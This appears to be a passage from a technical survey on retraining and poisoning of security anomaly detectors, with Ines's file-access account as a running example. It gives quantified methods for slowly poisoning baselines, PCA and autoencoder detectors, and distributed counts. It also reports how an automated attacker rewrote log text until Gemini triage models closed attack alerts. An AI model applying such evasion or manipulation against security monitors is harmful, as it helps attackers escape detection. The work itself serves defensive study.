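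In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at Google with far fewer labels. Their detector looks for reverse shells, commands that connect a computer to an attacker's machine and let the attacker control it. Deliberately loose rules reduce about 250 billion log events a day to 70,000, and a classifier scores these. After the system merges duplicates, analysts receive about one ticket every two days.

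The classifier started with 20,000 artificial examples that a language model had generated in about 20 minutes. Momeni and colleagues left one copy fixed and retrained another every day on the same examples plus the verdicts from all earlier investigations. These verdicts started with the same weight as the artificial data and lost it steadily over 180 days. After the retrained copy had collected labels for 180 days, the researchers compared how the two copies classified a year of distinct command lines.

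| Model | True positives | False positives | Share of detections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43 | 107 | 29% |
| Retrained daily | 53 | 30 | 64% |

The retrained model found all 43 of the fixed model's true positives and ten more. It avoided 86 of the fixed model's false positives and added nine of its own.

Analysts at Google also see the highest-scoring events, although active-learning research often favours cases near the threshold. Momeni and colleagues argue that attacks are so rare that the model still has more to learn from the ones it finds. This is a good reason to label likely attacks, but it does not help with attacks that score low. The comparison also does not count attacks that both models missed.

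The detector is a supervised classifier, not a baseline for each user. It classifies each command by its text, regardless of who typed it, and an analyst can usually tell from that text whether the command opens a reverse shell. But an analyst cannot tell from a record of 60 opened files whether Ines or a thief opened them. The test is therefore good evidence that feedback improves a narrow classifier in a real company, but weaker evidence that it would improve a behavioural baseline.

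### When an update loses old detections

Ndichu and Ozawa's experiment had a much less favourable result. Recall rose by about four percentage points, but the updated model lost 40.1% of the old model's detections and produced two and a half times as many false positives.

The STRAL system starts with a classifier made of 100 decision trees and uses ADWIN to detect changes in its scores. When the scores change, STRAL requests labels for up to 50 of the latest 5,000 events, half with scores nearest the threshold and half with the highest scores. Once it has at least 32 new labels, it adds up to ten trees trained only on that batch. The threshold stays the same throughout.

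Each alert carries the number of the detection rule that produced it. Recall fell from 52.5% to 47.4% for rules that had appeared in the original training data, but rose from 18.1% to 32.4% for new rules. One would expect this if the new trees adapted to recent alerts and became worse at handling older ones, although Ndichu and Ozawa caution that the comparison does not establish the cause.

They also tried other ways of choosing labels, using 2,000 labels each time.

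| Choice of labels | Recall | False positives per million benign events | Old detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 36.1% | 1,688 | none |
| Half nearest the threshold, half highest | 40.3% | 4,241 | 2,328 |
| Nearest the threshold | 40.5% | 3,894 | 2,333 |
| Highest scores | 50.3% | 4,747 | 1,224 |
| Random, at regular intervals | 44.7% | 3,660 | 835 |
| Random, after an ADWIN signal | 70.2% | 10,081 | 1,011 |

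Labelling randomly chosen events at regular intervals did better than STRAL's mixture on all three measures. About 1.9% of the events in this stream were important, so 2,000 random labels would include roughly 38 of them. The same number of random labels in raw logs would almost certainly include none. Even among alerts, the advantage was not consistent. On another stream, 2,000 random labels changed no decisions.

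Ndichu and Ozawa also tested an optional safeguard called Guard, which keeps a set of labelled examples. The set starts with up to 2,000 important alerts and 5,000 benign ones from before the stream began, and Guard later adds the newly requested labels. Before each update, the system runs the old and new models on this set. It accepts the new model only if recall does not fall and the false-positive rate does not rise.

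On the stream with the heavy losses, Guard rejected all 71 proposed updates. This preserved every old detection, but the model learned nothing from the 3,550 labels used. At 10 minutes each, these labels would take an analyst about 74 full shifts. STRAL without Guard used only 2,000 labels because labelling stopped when the model reached its maximum of 500 trees. With Guard, the model never grew, so labelling continued. On the complete dataset, which is about ten times as large, Guard accepted one of 511 updates. That update added 1,935 detections and lost none, but the run used 25,550 labels.

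Passing the check does not guarantee that an update will work well on later events. On another stream, Guard accepted 7 of 15 updates and reduced false positives from 522 to 471, but the final model missed two attacks that the original had detected.

An easier way to avoid losses is to run both models and raise an alert when either does. On the stream with the heavy losses, this would have found 54.8% of the important alerts, compared with 40.3% for the updated model alone, but it would have produced 4,322 false positives instead of 3,517. A second model can never remove the first one's false alerts, so this works better as a temporary measure than a permanent design.

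### Why the two tests disagree

The Google detector has the narrower task of finding reverse shells. Reverse shells behave the same way from year to year, so an old label usually remains correct. Ndichu and Ozawa's alert stream covered many kinds of activity, and nearly half of the important alerts came from detection rules absent from the original training data.

The two systems also use old data differently. Google's model trains every day on the original examples and past verdicts, while STRAL's new trees are trained only on the latest batch. A variant of STRAL suggests that this difference matters. It rebuilt a random forest, another model made of decision trees, each time from the original data and all the labels so far. It lost only 47 of about 4,800 old detections, or 1%, and gained 7,294.

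But this variant also increased false positives from 8 to 19,638. STRAL never adjusts its threshold, whereas Google recalculates it after every retraining to keep the expected number of tickets near a chosen target. A new model can assign higher scores to everything, so an old threshold lets through far too many alerts. Neither study tested these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

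The Google test is also too small to rule out lost detections. If a model loses none of 43 detections, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%, using a 95% confidence limit, though that is far below the 40% in STRAL's worst stream. Together, the two studies give people who maintain detectors a reason to train on old and new examples, reset the threshold after every update and count lost detections separately from recall.

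### Wrong labels, fatigue and delay

Ndichu and Ozawa's simulation supplied each requested label immediately and without errors. Real analysts make mistakes, and even a small error rate does serious harm when attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who reads 48 alerts a shift would see a real attack about once in 200 shifts.

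Suppose analysts wrongly label 1% of benign alerts as attacks. If one in 10,000 alerts is a real attack, they will mislabel about 100 benign alerts, and about 99% of the "attack" labels will be wrong. A classifier trained on those labels would mostly learn the analysts' mistakes. This problem affects Google's tickets less because a much larger share of them is real, but Momeni and colleagues note that an analyst may still escalate a ticket for a reason unrelated to the command that caused it, or close it because of some other issue.

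Fatigue makes the opposite error more likely. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face constant false alarms start to suppress whole classes of alerts, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the severity the tool assigns. A "benign" label may then mean only that the tool gave the alert a low severity. The evidence on how much accuracy declines is thin. It comes largely from analysts' own impressions, and few of the survey's 87 main studies tested anything in a working SOC.

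Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, found a possible sign of this dependence in 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled. The category field, assigned by the alerting system, was almost enough by itself to predict the analysts' verdict. For a randomly chosen pair of one real threat and one benign alert, ranking them by category put the threat higher 99.5% of the time.

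The categories may be very good, analysts may follow them, or someone may have adjusted them to match earlier verdicts. In the last two cases, a model trained on the labels would learn to copy the alerting system, including its errors. Ghifiardi and Rachman confirmed that their code does not use verdicts to calculate the field, but recommended an audit of how the categories came about. A SOC could also ask analysts to label a sample of alerts with the category hidden and compare the results.

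Analysts can also disagree without either being wrong. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) treats conflicting verdicts as differences in judgement about a company's priorities and the risks it accepts. The right verdict can change over time too. For example, once a firewall blocks a hostile address, an alert about that address may no longer need an analyst. The system therefore collects new labels when standards shift instead of reusing the old ones.

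A weakness of Guard is that it evaluates each update partly against old labels. If those labels are out of date, Guard may reject a correct update because it disagrees with them. Google's method of reducing a label's weight over 180 days is a reasonable compromise, although rare attacks may need a longer period.

Verdicts also arrive late. If an investigation of Ines's account takes two weeks, a baseline that updates every night may include ten days of theft by the time it ends. With 25 extra files on each of those days, her 30-day average would rise from 40 to about 48. A correct label then helps only if the system can find those days, remove them and recalculate the baseline. Even prompt review may not stop slow poisoning if each day looks harmless by itself.

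### A language model in place of the analyst

A language model can assess an alert in seconds at any hour. Canale took the alerts from one of his fusion pipelines, which had detected 39 attacks in the simulated period, and gave each one to two models, the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the stronger Gemini 4. The models also received up to 25 of the events behind each alert and information about the people and machines involved. If a model classified an alert as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

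| Who decides | False alerts a day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks from analysts' view. No answer cited an event that was missing from the alert, so invented evidence did not cause these errors.

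*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is a useful guide to measuring such errors. It reports the share of closed alerts that were benign, the share of attack alerts that were closed, and the share of alerts left for analysts. About four in ten of the alerts flash-lite closed belonged to attacks, so it was unreliable by the first measure. That measure is misleading on its own when attacks are very rare. If only 0.01% of alerts are real, a system that closes every alert is right 99.99% of the time.

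Under the fixed limits in the table, the model may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the pipeline's risk score is below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had hidden, but added 4.6 false alerts a day.

An intruder can also influence the model through text in the logs, such as the stated reason for an action. Canale let an automated attacker revise this text after seeing each verdict. Within eight attempts, the attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept open, or 30% with the rule in place. Gemini 4 was harder to mislead, closing 17% within four attempts, or 8% with the rule. The successful texts were plausible explanations, such as a claim that a team had authorised the work, so a filter that looks for instructions to the model would not catch them.

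Canale then built a complete pipeline that leaves fewer decisions to the model. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 judges the rest under the same confidence rule. Across three simulated worlds, the pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 went to analysts regardless of the model's decision, and none of the other 25 was dropped. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

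The fixed rules account for only part of this result. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, because the graph had spread suspicion to several people and machines. In one world, recall was 37% when Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from the simpler pipeline and 67% when it reviewed alerts from the graph, with the same number of false alerts. Without the confidence rule, the complete pipeline would have missed only four more attacks across the three worlds.

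After its perfect record, the model hid four attacks in three new worlds. A language model also cannot recover attacks that never reach it, and the whole pipeline found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of its tuning.

Training a model on labelled alerts does not necessarily make its verdicts reliable. Canale trained a small open model on examples of correct verdicts, and the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, raised this rate to between 43% and 86%. A second round of training on examples lowered it to 13%. All the trained versions gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a rule based on confidence could not filter out the wrong ones.

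Chen and colleagues used real alerts from a large company and a stricter condition. Their system repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and accepts a version only if, on a set of 100 past alerts, the model closes none that analysts had escalated. If no version meets this condition, analysts continue to handle everything. They tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The last column below follows from their reported accuracy.

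| Type of alert | Later alerts that analysts escalated | Share the model also escalated | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Stolen password hashes | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The model had a perfect record on past alerts, but on suspicious programs it closed about 12 of the 60 alerts that analysts had escalated. The other results are encouraging, though five out of five is weak evidence, since a system that catches only 55% of such alerts would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The evaluation also treated the analysts' verdicts as correct, so the model got credit for dismissing any attack that an analyst had wrongly dismissed.

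A language model can therefore reduce the queue, but its verdicts cannot yet safely replace analysts' labels in training. A detector that learned from every alert the model closed would treat the attacks hidden among them as normal.

Chen and colleagues propose that analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts, and that a single missed threat trigger a new round of rewriting. A larger sample is likely to reveal a missed threat sooner. If 1% of closed alerts are real attacks and analysts recheck ten a day, they still have a 37% chance of finding none in ten days.

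## Estimating how much slow poisoning a detector can withstand

Some days of hostile activity will enter a baseline as normal, because an analyst approves them or nobody looks at them. Whoever maintains the detector therefore needs to know how far such days can shift the baseline. For a detector that measures distance from an average, a short calculation gives the answer in advance.

Kloft and Laskov did this calculation for the centroid detector, extending work that Nelson and Joseph published in 2006. They measure the attacker's progress by D, the distance the centre has moved towards his target divided by the radius of the detector's acceptance region. For Ines's account, the centre is her average of 40 files a day and the radius is 25 files. A day of 400 files will pass once the average reaches 375, so the thief has to move it by 335 files, which is a D of 13.4.

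### Keeping all data or forgetting some

The attacker makes the fastest progress by always adding the most extreme point that still passes, one radius from the current centre in the direction of his target. If the average covers N points, including the new one, that point moves it by 1/N of a radius. A detector that starts with n points and keeps everything has therefore moved by

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)

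after i attack points. This sum is at most ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. Each point achieves less than the one before because the store of data keeps growing.

If the detector's memory has a fixed size n, every attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, and the attacker needs only nD points. Kloft and Laskov proved this for a detector that removes an average point whenever it adds a new one. This update rule is the same as the weighted average described earlier, with α = 1/n.

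A sliding window is even easier to poison. Counts keep rising during an attack, so the oldest day's count is below the average, and dropping it raises the average further. A step-by-step calculation shows that for large shifts the attacker needs little more than half as many points as he does against the weighted average, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent. Both rules do give him steady progress. The table gives the number of attack points for n = 1,000.

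| Shift D, in radii | All data kept (minimum) | Weighted average | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 96 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | about 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | about 2,670 |

On Ines's account, a detector that started with 30 days of history and kept everything would withstand the thief for about 20 million working days. A weighted average with α = 1/30 would accept a day of 400 files after 402 working days. A 30-day sliding window would accept it after about 213 working days, or roughly ten months.

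Keeping all data gives little protection against an attack that lies close to the boundary, as the row for D = 0.1 shows. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 types of real web-server exploit against a centroid trained on 1,000 normal web requests and found them only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Even for the most distant exploit, keeping all the data would raise the minimum number of attack points from 179 to 196.

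All these figures assume the worst case, in which the attacker always knows where the centre is. An attacker who has to guess makes slower progress.

### Why the ability to adapt makes poisoning cheap

A detector that never discards old data adapts slowly, which makes it secure against large shifts but also impractical. Suppose it has 1,000 days of Ines's history when she moves to the job where she opens 80 files a day. Even if it learns from every new day, it will raise an alert on each of the next 600 working days, compared with only 12 for the detector with a 30-day window.

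The same flexibility helps a thief. If Ines's file count grows steadily, the average of the last 30 days lags 15.5 days behind it. Her count can therefore rise by 1.6 files every working day without exceeding the average by more than the limit of 25, and a thief can raise it at the same rate. The weighted average lags 30 days behind, which reduces the maximum rate to 0.83 files a day for both of them.

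A maintainer can compare these rates with how quickly real work changes. When Ines's count climbed from 40 to 80 over a year, it grew by about 0.16 files per working day. The sliding window allows ten times that rate and the weighted average five times, so a thief can raise the count faster than her work did without being detected.

Choosing more carefully which data to forget does not necessarily make the detector safer. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored point most similar to the new one, which preserves variety. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker still made steady progress, and progressed faster than against the weighted average when each point consisted of many measurements. Kloft and Laskov repeated the attack with real web requests, using 250 training points and one exploit of each of the 20 types. Progress was about half as fast as theory predicts for the weighted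 average, partly because the attacker could only approximate the ideal points with valid requests. Even so, the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35% of the training data.

How much poisoning helps an attacker also depends on whether he can divide up his theft. A thief who wants 400 files and can see the day's count can take them in 16 working days by staying at a fixed daily limit of 65. If the limit moves up with a 30-day window, he needs 14 days, so poisoning saves him only two. Over 250 working days, however, he can take 6,250 files under the fixed limit and about 54,500 under the moving one. Poisoning helps most in long campaigns and in thefts that have to happen all at once.

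### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

An attacker rarely produces all the data that a detector learns from. Let v be his share of the new training points, and assume that the honest points keep their original average. A hostile point lies one radius ahead of the centre, while the honest points lie on average D radii behind it. Each new point therefore moves the centre by an expected

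[v − (1 − v)D]/n radii.

The centre stops moving when D = v/(1 − v), where the honest data pull it back as much as the attack pushes it away. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can expect to shift the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long he continues. The limit rises to one radius if he controls half the data, and to four radii if he controls 80%.

This limit does not depend on the memory size n, but a larger n makes the approach to it slower. With n = 1,000 and an attacker share of 5%, the centre covers half of the possible distance after about 730 new points, of which the attacker supplies 36.

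The limit is less reliable when the memory is small, because the formula gives only the average shift. Kloft and Laskov also derived an upper bound on the variation around that average. For a share v of 5%, the long-run standard deviation is at most 0.024 radii when the memory size n is 1,000, but the bound rises to 0.14 radii when n is 30. The larger bound is more than twice the expected shift of v/(1 − v), so chance may move a small baseline much further than that.

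The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. This is true of the simple detector on Ines's account, since it never alerts on a low count. A detector that measures distance in all directions starts to reject honest points on the far side of the region as the centre moves away from them. This increases the attacker's share of the accepted data, which speeds up the attack.

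Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning if it rejects more than a share α of the honest points. The limit becomes

[v + α(1 − v)]/[(1 − v)(1 − α)].

With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

They compared the theory with their web-server exploits. The formula predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit with the highest prediction, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. This is a close match, but for only one exploit.

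Kloft and Laskov thought that such shares could be very hard to reach on a busy site, but they might not be on a quieter one. If a site receives 100,000 honest requests a day, an attacker can reach 15.2% of the traffic by sending about 18,000 requests a day, or one every five seconds.

Concept drift breaks the assumption that honest data keep a fixed average. Suppose Ines's work grows from 40 to 60 files a day, or 0.8 radii, while a thief tops up her count on 5% of days. The centre will settle about 0.85 radii from where it began. The thief still contributes only 0.05, but the total shift has no fixed limit. In a detector that also rejects high counts, this honest growth would trigger the rule about rejected points and stop the learning just when the detector needs to adapt.

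### Personal and peer-group baselines

Kloft and Laskov studied web traffic, so applying their formula to user accounts is an inference. It suggests that a personal baseline offers very little resistance to a malicious insider. If Ines herself is the thief, she supplies every point in her baseline, so her share is close to 100% and v/(1 − v) sets no useful limit.

An outsider using her account can raise the average less if he does nothing on some days. If he acts on four days out of five, the average settles at about 140 files, and a day of 400 will still raise an alert. To get that day past the detector, he needs to control about 93% of the working days. One honest day in every 14 working days (nearly three weeks) is therefore just about enough to stop him, provided that the detector learns from it and chance variation does not help him.

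In a peer group of ten clerks with equal weight, one account supplies 10% of the data and can move the group's average by about 0.11 radii, or 2.8 files if the radius is again 25. In a group of 100, one account can move the average by a quarter of a file. Three clerks working together in the group of ten could move it by 10.7 files.

This calculation depends on what the detector counts as a training point. If it learns from individual file accesses instead of daily totals, a busy account has more influence. A clerk who opens 400 files while nine colleagues open 40 each supplies 53% of the accesses. A maintainer should therefore calculate v from the records that enter training.

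### The original frog-boiling experiments

Research on network coordinate systems established the term "frog-boiling attack". These systems give each computer a position in an imaginary space, where the distance between two positions estimates how long messages take to travel between the two computers. Computers regularly request each other's positions and adjust their own in response. The system can therefore estimate delays without measuring every pair.

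In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues tested a system with a filter that rejects unusual reports. They ran it on 200 to 600 machines in PlanetLab, a research network, and let the machines' positions settle for two hours before adding attackers. Each attacker first reported a plausible position, then shifted it slightly every time another computer asked for it. The filter accepted each small step because it compared new reports with those it had recently accepted.

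With 5% attackers telling small, consistent lies, the median error in the filtered system's estimated delays reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours, compared with about 11% without an attack. The older method of telling large lies by reporting random positions did less damage, even with 11% attackers and no filter, producing an error of 20% to 23%.

This appears to contradict the limit of 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data. The likely explanation is that the honest data did not keep a fixed average. An honest computer that had accepted a false position changed its own position and reported the new one to others, so the honest computers spread the error instead of counteracting it.

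A peer-group baseline for file access should be safer in this respect, because a thief on Ines's account does not change how many files her colleagues open. The danger returns if a detector trains on its own earlier outputs, because an event that a poisoned model has scored as normal is not independent evidence of what is normal.

Chan-Tin and colleagues also attacked a system whose trusted computers set the filter's parameters, and another in which computers vouched for one another's positions. Both attacks split the network into two groups that appeared far apart. In the system with trusted computers, the median error hardly rose, so a maintainer who watched only that figure would have missed the attack.

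### Poisoning a traffic detector

Attackers can also poison a detector by making normal behaviour look more variable. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for large backbone networks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four directions in which traffic measurements vary most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alert when too much traffic falls outside them.

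The experiment used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector received 54 traffic measurements every five minutes and learned a new model each week. The attacker controlled one site and planned to flood one route the following week, so he first added varying amounts of useless traffic to that route. PCA bases its normal directions on where traffic varies most, so the added traffic shifted the next model's normal directions towards the route, and more of the flood passed as normal.

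Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. When the attacker added an average of 4% extra traffic to the affected links, the miss rate doubled, and 10% extra traffic raised it to 24%. Slow poisoning was more effective. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week over three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Using more than four normal directions did not solve the problem.

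*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the slow attack as needing much less extra traffic but a moderately longer campaign. An attacker has reason to choose it if the defender looks only for large increases in volume.

The centroid formulas do not cover this attack because they assume a fixed radius. This matters for any baseline that sets its limit from past variation. Suppose the limit on Ines's account is the average plus three standard deviations, or 40 + 3 × 8 = 64 files. If a thief brings the count to exactly 64 every day for 30 days, the average becomes 64, the variation disappears and the limit stays at 64. If he does this only every other day, he takes half as many files, but the average becomes 52, the standard deviation is about 13 and the limit rises to about 92.

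*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates three poisoning schemes and develops a defence for the same kind of detector. The defence replaces ordinary PCA with a more robust method, which limits how much extreme measurements can influence the model of normal traffic.

Robust statistics such as the median can protect a peer group with one bad member, but not a personal baseline that the attacker fills by himself. If a thief controls 10% of the days in a baseline, he can expect to raise the average by up to 2.8 files. With Ines's usual variation, he can raise the median by only about 1.1, because the median doesn't depend on how far the hostile counts exceed it. But if he controls every day, his data soon fills half of a 30-day window. The median then rises by 25 files about every 15 or 16 days, as fast as the average.

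### Autoencoders in industrial plants

The results so far concern averages and PCA, but many current detectors use neural networks. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reached a much more reassuring conclusion about an autoencoder that monitors industrial equipment. They used recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research, covering seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. They selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank would overflow.

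Their attacker could falsify readings and knew everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. The detector learned only from data that had not raised an alert. The researchers generated the poison in two ways. The first method moves the false readings from normal towards the planned attack in steps, retraining the model along the way and taking a shorter step whenever the detector raises an alert. The second works backwards through the training process to calculate which change in the readings would most reduce the model's error on the attack.

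Neither method made the detector accept any of the ten attacks at full strength. After Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the size of the false readings, four attacks passed. One of these needed no poison because its score was already below the threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it. For the other three, adding two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning. The researchers suggested that physical processes leave an attacker little freedom, since a false water level also has to agree with the flow into the tank. They also thought the small network could not learn the attack without making errors on normal data.

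Their extended study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), largely reversed this result. They simulated seven of the ten attacks again. Using the method that moves step by step towards the attack, they got six past the detector at every input sequence length they tried, with between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. With the standard alert threshold, the seventh also passed at every length and needed only one or two poisoned sequences. With the threshold halved, it passed only when the detector examined sequences of two measurements. The models used three or four related signals, so a few extra sensors were not a dependable defence.

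The attacks differed between the two studies, which probably explains part of the reversal. In the 2020 study, some false readings lay far outside the normal range, including one that reached 1.8 where normal values ran from 0 to 1. In the 2022 simulations, the attacker changed a reading by no more than the width of the normal range.

The earlier study also had no record of what the sensors would have shown without the attack, which made it harder to find a good starting point for the poison. Kravchik and colleagues judged reconstructions of those readings too imprecise, so they applied the attacks to clean recordings instead. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The 2020 result still shows that some extreme attacks were hard to hide by poisoning the detector, but it no longer supports a general claim that such autoencoders resist poisoning.

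The alert threshold made a large difference in both studies. The standard setting in 2022 was 0.2, although the detector could have used 0.05 on the SWaT data without raising false alerts. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more poison or made the attack fail. The centroid formula predicts the same effect because it measures distance in radii. If the limit on Ines's account were 12.5 files above her average instead of 25, a day of 400 files would require a shift of 27.8 radii instead of 13.4. The lower limit would also cause more false alerts on her honest busy days.

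The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. Kravchik and colleagues created poison for an autoencoder and used it against another type of neural network. None of the 70 combinations they tried got the attack past the second detector. The poison still lowered that detector's error on the attack by a similar amount, so keeping the model secret may only mean that an attacker needs more poison.

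### A plant that reacts to the poison

Recorded data are a limited test because false readings in a recording do not change what happens next. In a working plant, automatic controllers respond to false readings by opening valves or changing flows. Kravchik and colleagues therefore also attacked a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Each attack falsified one sensor's readings and aimed to trigger a shutdown later, elsewhere in the plant.

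The plant's reactions made poisoning much harder, because controllers changed other readings in ways that could expose the attacker, and the poison could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict when it would shut down. With these models, all four attacks succeeded.

| False reading | Poisoned sequences | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
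|---|---|---|---|
| Higher flow of a raw material | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Higher flow out of the separator | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| Lower flow out of the separator | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Constant flow out of the separator | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 alerts that remained came immediately before the shutdown, too late to give operators a useful warning.

The four successes show that an attacker can overcome the plant's reactions, though few attackers would have an accurate simulator and enough time for this preparation. Such an attack is probably easier on an office account. If a thief opens 20 extra files, no controller changes Ines's other activity in response, although she or a colleague may notice something odd.

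Kravchik and colleagues point out that a long campaign can also work against the attacker, because ordinary changes in the plant may make the poison ineffective and operators have more chances to notice it. Their experiments do not measure how often either happens.

None of these studies gives a formula for an autoencoder like the one for the centroid, so a maintainer has to estimate the autoencoder's resistance by experiment. This involves adding increasing amounts of poison to copies of the training data and recording when a chosen attack first goes undetected. The trials should include periods when honest behaviour is changing, because the simple bound is least reliable then.

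## Protecting the retraining process

On a Tuesday, a thief opens enough extra files from Ines's account to bring her total for the day to 65. This triggers no alert, so a detector that retrains every night will treat that day's activity as normal by Wednesday morning. A maintainer can place several safeguards between the log and the released model.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Cost in slower adaptation | How its failure shows |
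|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one account's contribution | One account dominating the baseline | Large honest changes count only in part | Several accounts together still move the baseline |
| Delayed admission | Poison that investigators find during the wait | The model learns every honest change later | Investigators confirm attacks whose records are already in the model |
| Comparison with an old trusted model | Shifts too small to notice between two updates | Updates wait while someone looks for the cause | A known attack scores low in both models |
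| Tests on stored attacks | Updates that lose known detections | Rejected updates leave the model out of date | The model passes, then misses a variant of a stored attack |
| Rollback | Lasting damage from poison found late | The model loses honest changes learned since | The same shift returns after the next retraining |

### Limiting what one account contributes

In a personal baseline, the limit has to apply to each day. Suppose the detector still accepts 65 files, but never counts a day as more than 10 files above the current average when it retrains. The thief then needs about 525 working days, instead of 213, before a day of 400 files passes. The limit also makes the detector slower to adapt when Ines moves to the job with 80 files a day. Even if it learns from days that raised alerts, the alerts continue for 28 working days instead of 12.

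Limits are harder to set in a baseline that many machines share. The security company F-Secure studied this with a detector of unusual program launches, which is close to UEBA. Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start a command line, but Word almost never starts a command line itself. Leaving out some small constants, the detector scores a launch of program b by program a as

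P(a starts b) / [P(a starts any program) × P(any program starts b)].

A low score means that two common programs make a rare pair. Each machine counts its own launches, a central server adds up the counts, and the detector sorts the scores into categories from common to highly anomalous.

Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, attacked this model on 247 machines that reported 22.5 million launches in a day. They submitted false counts once, from one machine they controlled. They made a chosen pair look common by inflating its count, which always worked when they added 20% to the number they had calculated. A few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough if either program was fairly uncommon, compared with the roughly 91,000 real launches that the average machine reported. They could also make the pair look less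 unusual by adding other rare launches instead.

Giving every machine equal weight as a defence against poisoning can make poisoning easier, because it also shrinks the contribution of busy honest machines. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, found this in a test with 3,149 machines. The count needed to make a pair look common fell from 2.7 million to about 40,000 for one of their five test pairs, although it rose for two others.

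Using the median count instead of the sum stopped a single hostile machine from inflating any of the five pairs. With five hostile machines the attack succeeded for four pairs, and with ten it succeeded for all five. Ten machines are only 0.3% of the total, but at most five honest machines had reported any one pair, so the attackers outnumbered the honest machines reporting it. The bound on an attacker's share of machines is therefore misleading for rare events unless it counts only the machines that report the event.

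The median also distorted the model when there was no attack, moving common pairs by 0.92 categories on average. Marchal and colleagues warned that some highly anomalous pairs could end up in the most common category, which is what a poisoner wants.

### Checking contributions before combining them

Marchal and colleagues had more success with a second anomaly detector that examines each machine's contribution before the server adds it. For each of the nine rarer categories, it measures the share of the machine's launches that fall into that category and the share that come from the category's most frequent pair. It learns from benign contributions which combinations of these 18 numbers are normal.

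For each of the five pairs, this check found all 1,000 poisoned contributions in the test. When the researchers split an attack among 50 machines, it found at least 49 of them. In *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, Patel (2021) explains that such a high rate is necessary because an attacker who can choose which machine to poison needs only one full-strength contribution to get through.

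The check then ran for three months on more than 40,000 contributions a day and rejected between 20 and 80 of them. The team examined 20 machines whose contributions it had rejected repeatedly. Of these, five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, and two were undergoing penetration tests. Keeping the penetration tests out of the baseline is useful, but if the baseline never learns the servers' routine work, that work may keep raising alerts.

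The low rejection rate and the perfect detection of inflated counts come from different settings. The tests with inflated counts used a strict setting, which wrongly rejects 6.1% of benign contributions, or about 2,400 a day at this scale. The three-month run used a looser setting that rejects 0.1%. The looser setting did catch every contribution that added unrelated rare launches.

These attacks were also meant to succeed in a single update, and none was adapted to the check. A patient attacker could spread the false counts over months. Kirichenko and colleagues found that comparing a machine with its own past exposed large injections, but a few hundred false launches remained hard to detect. A machine that was hostile from the beginning has no clean history to compare against.

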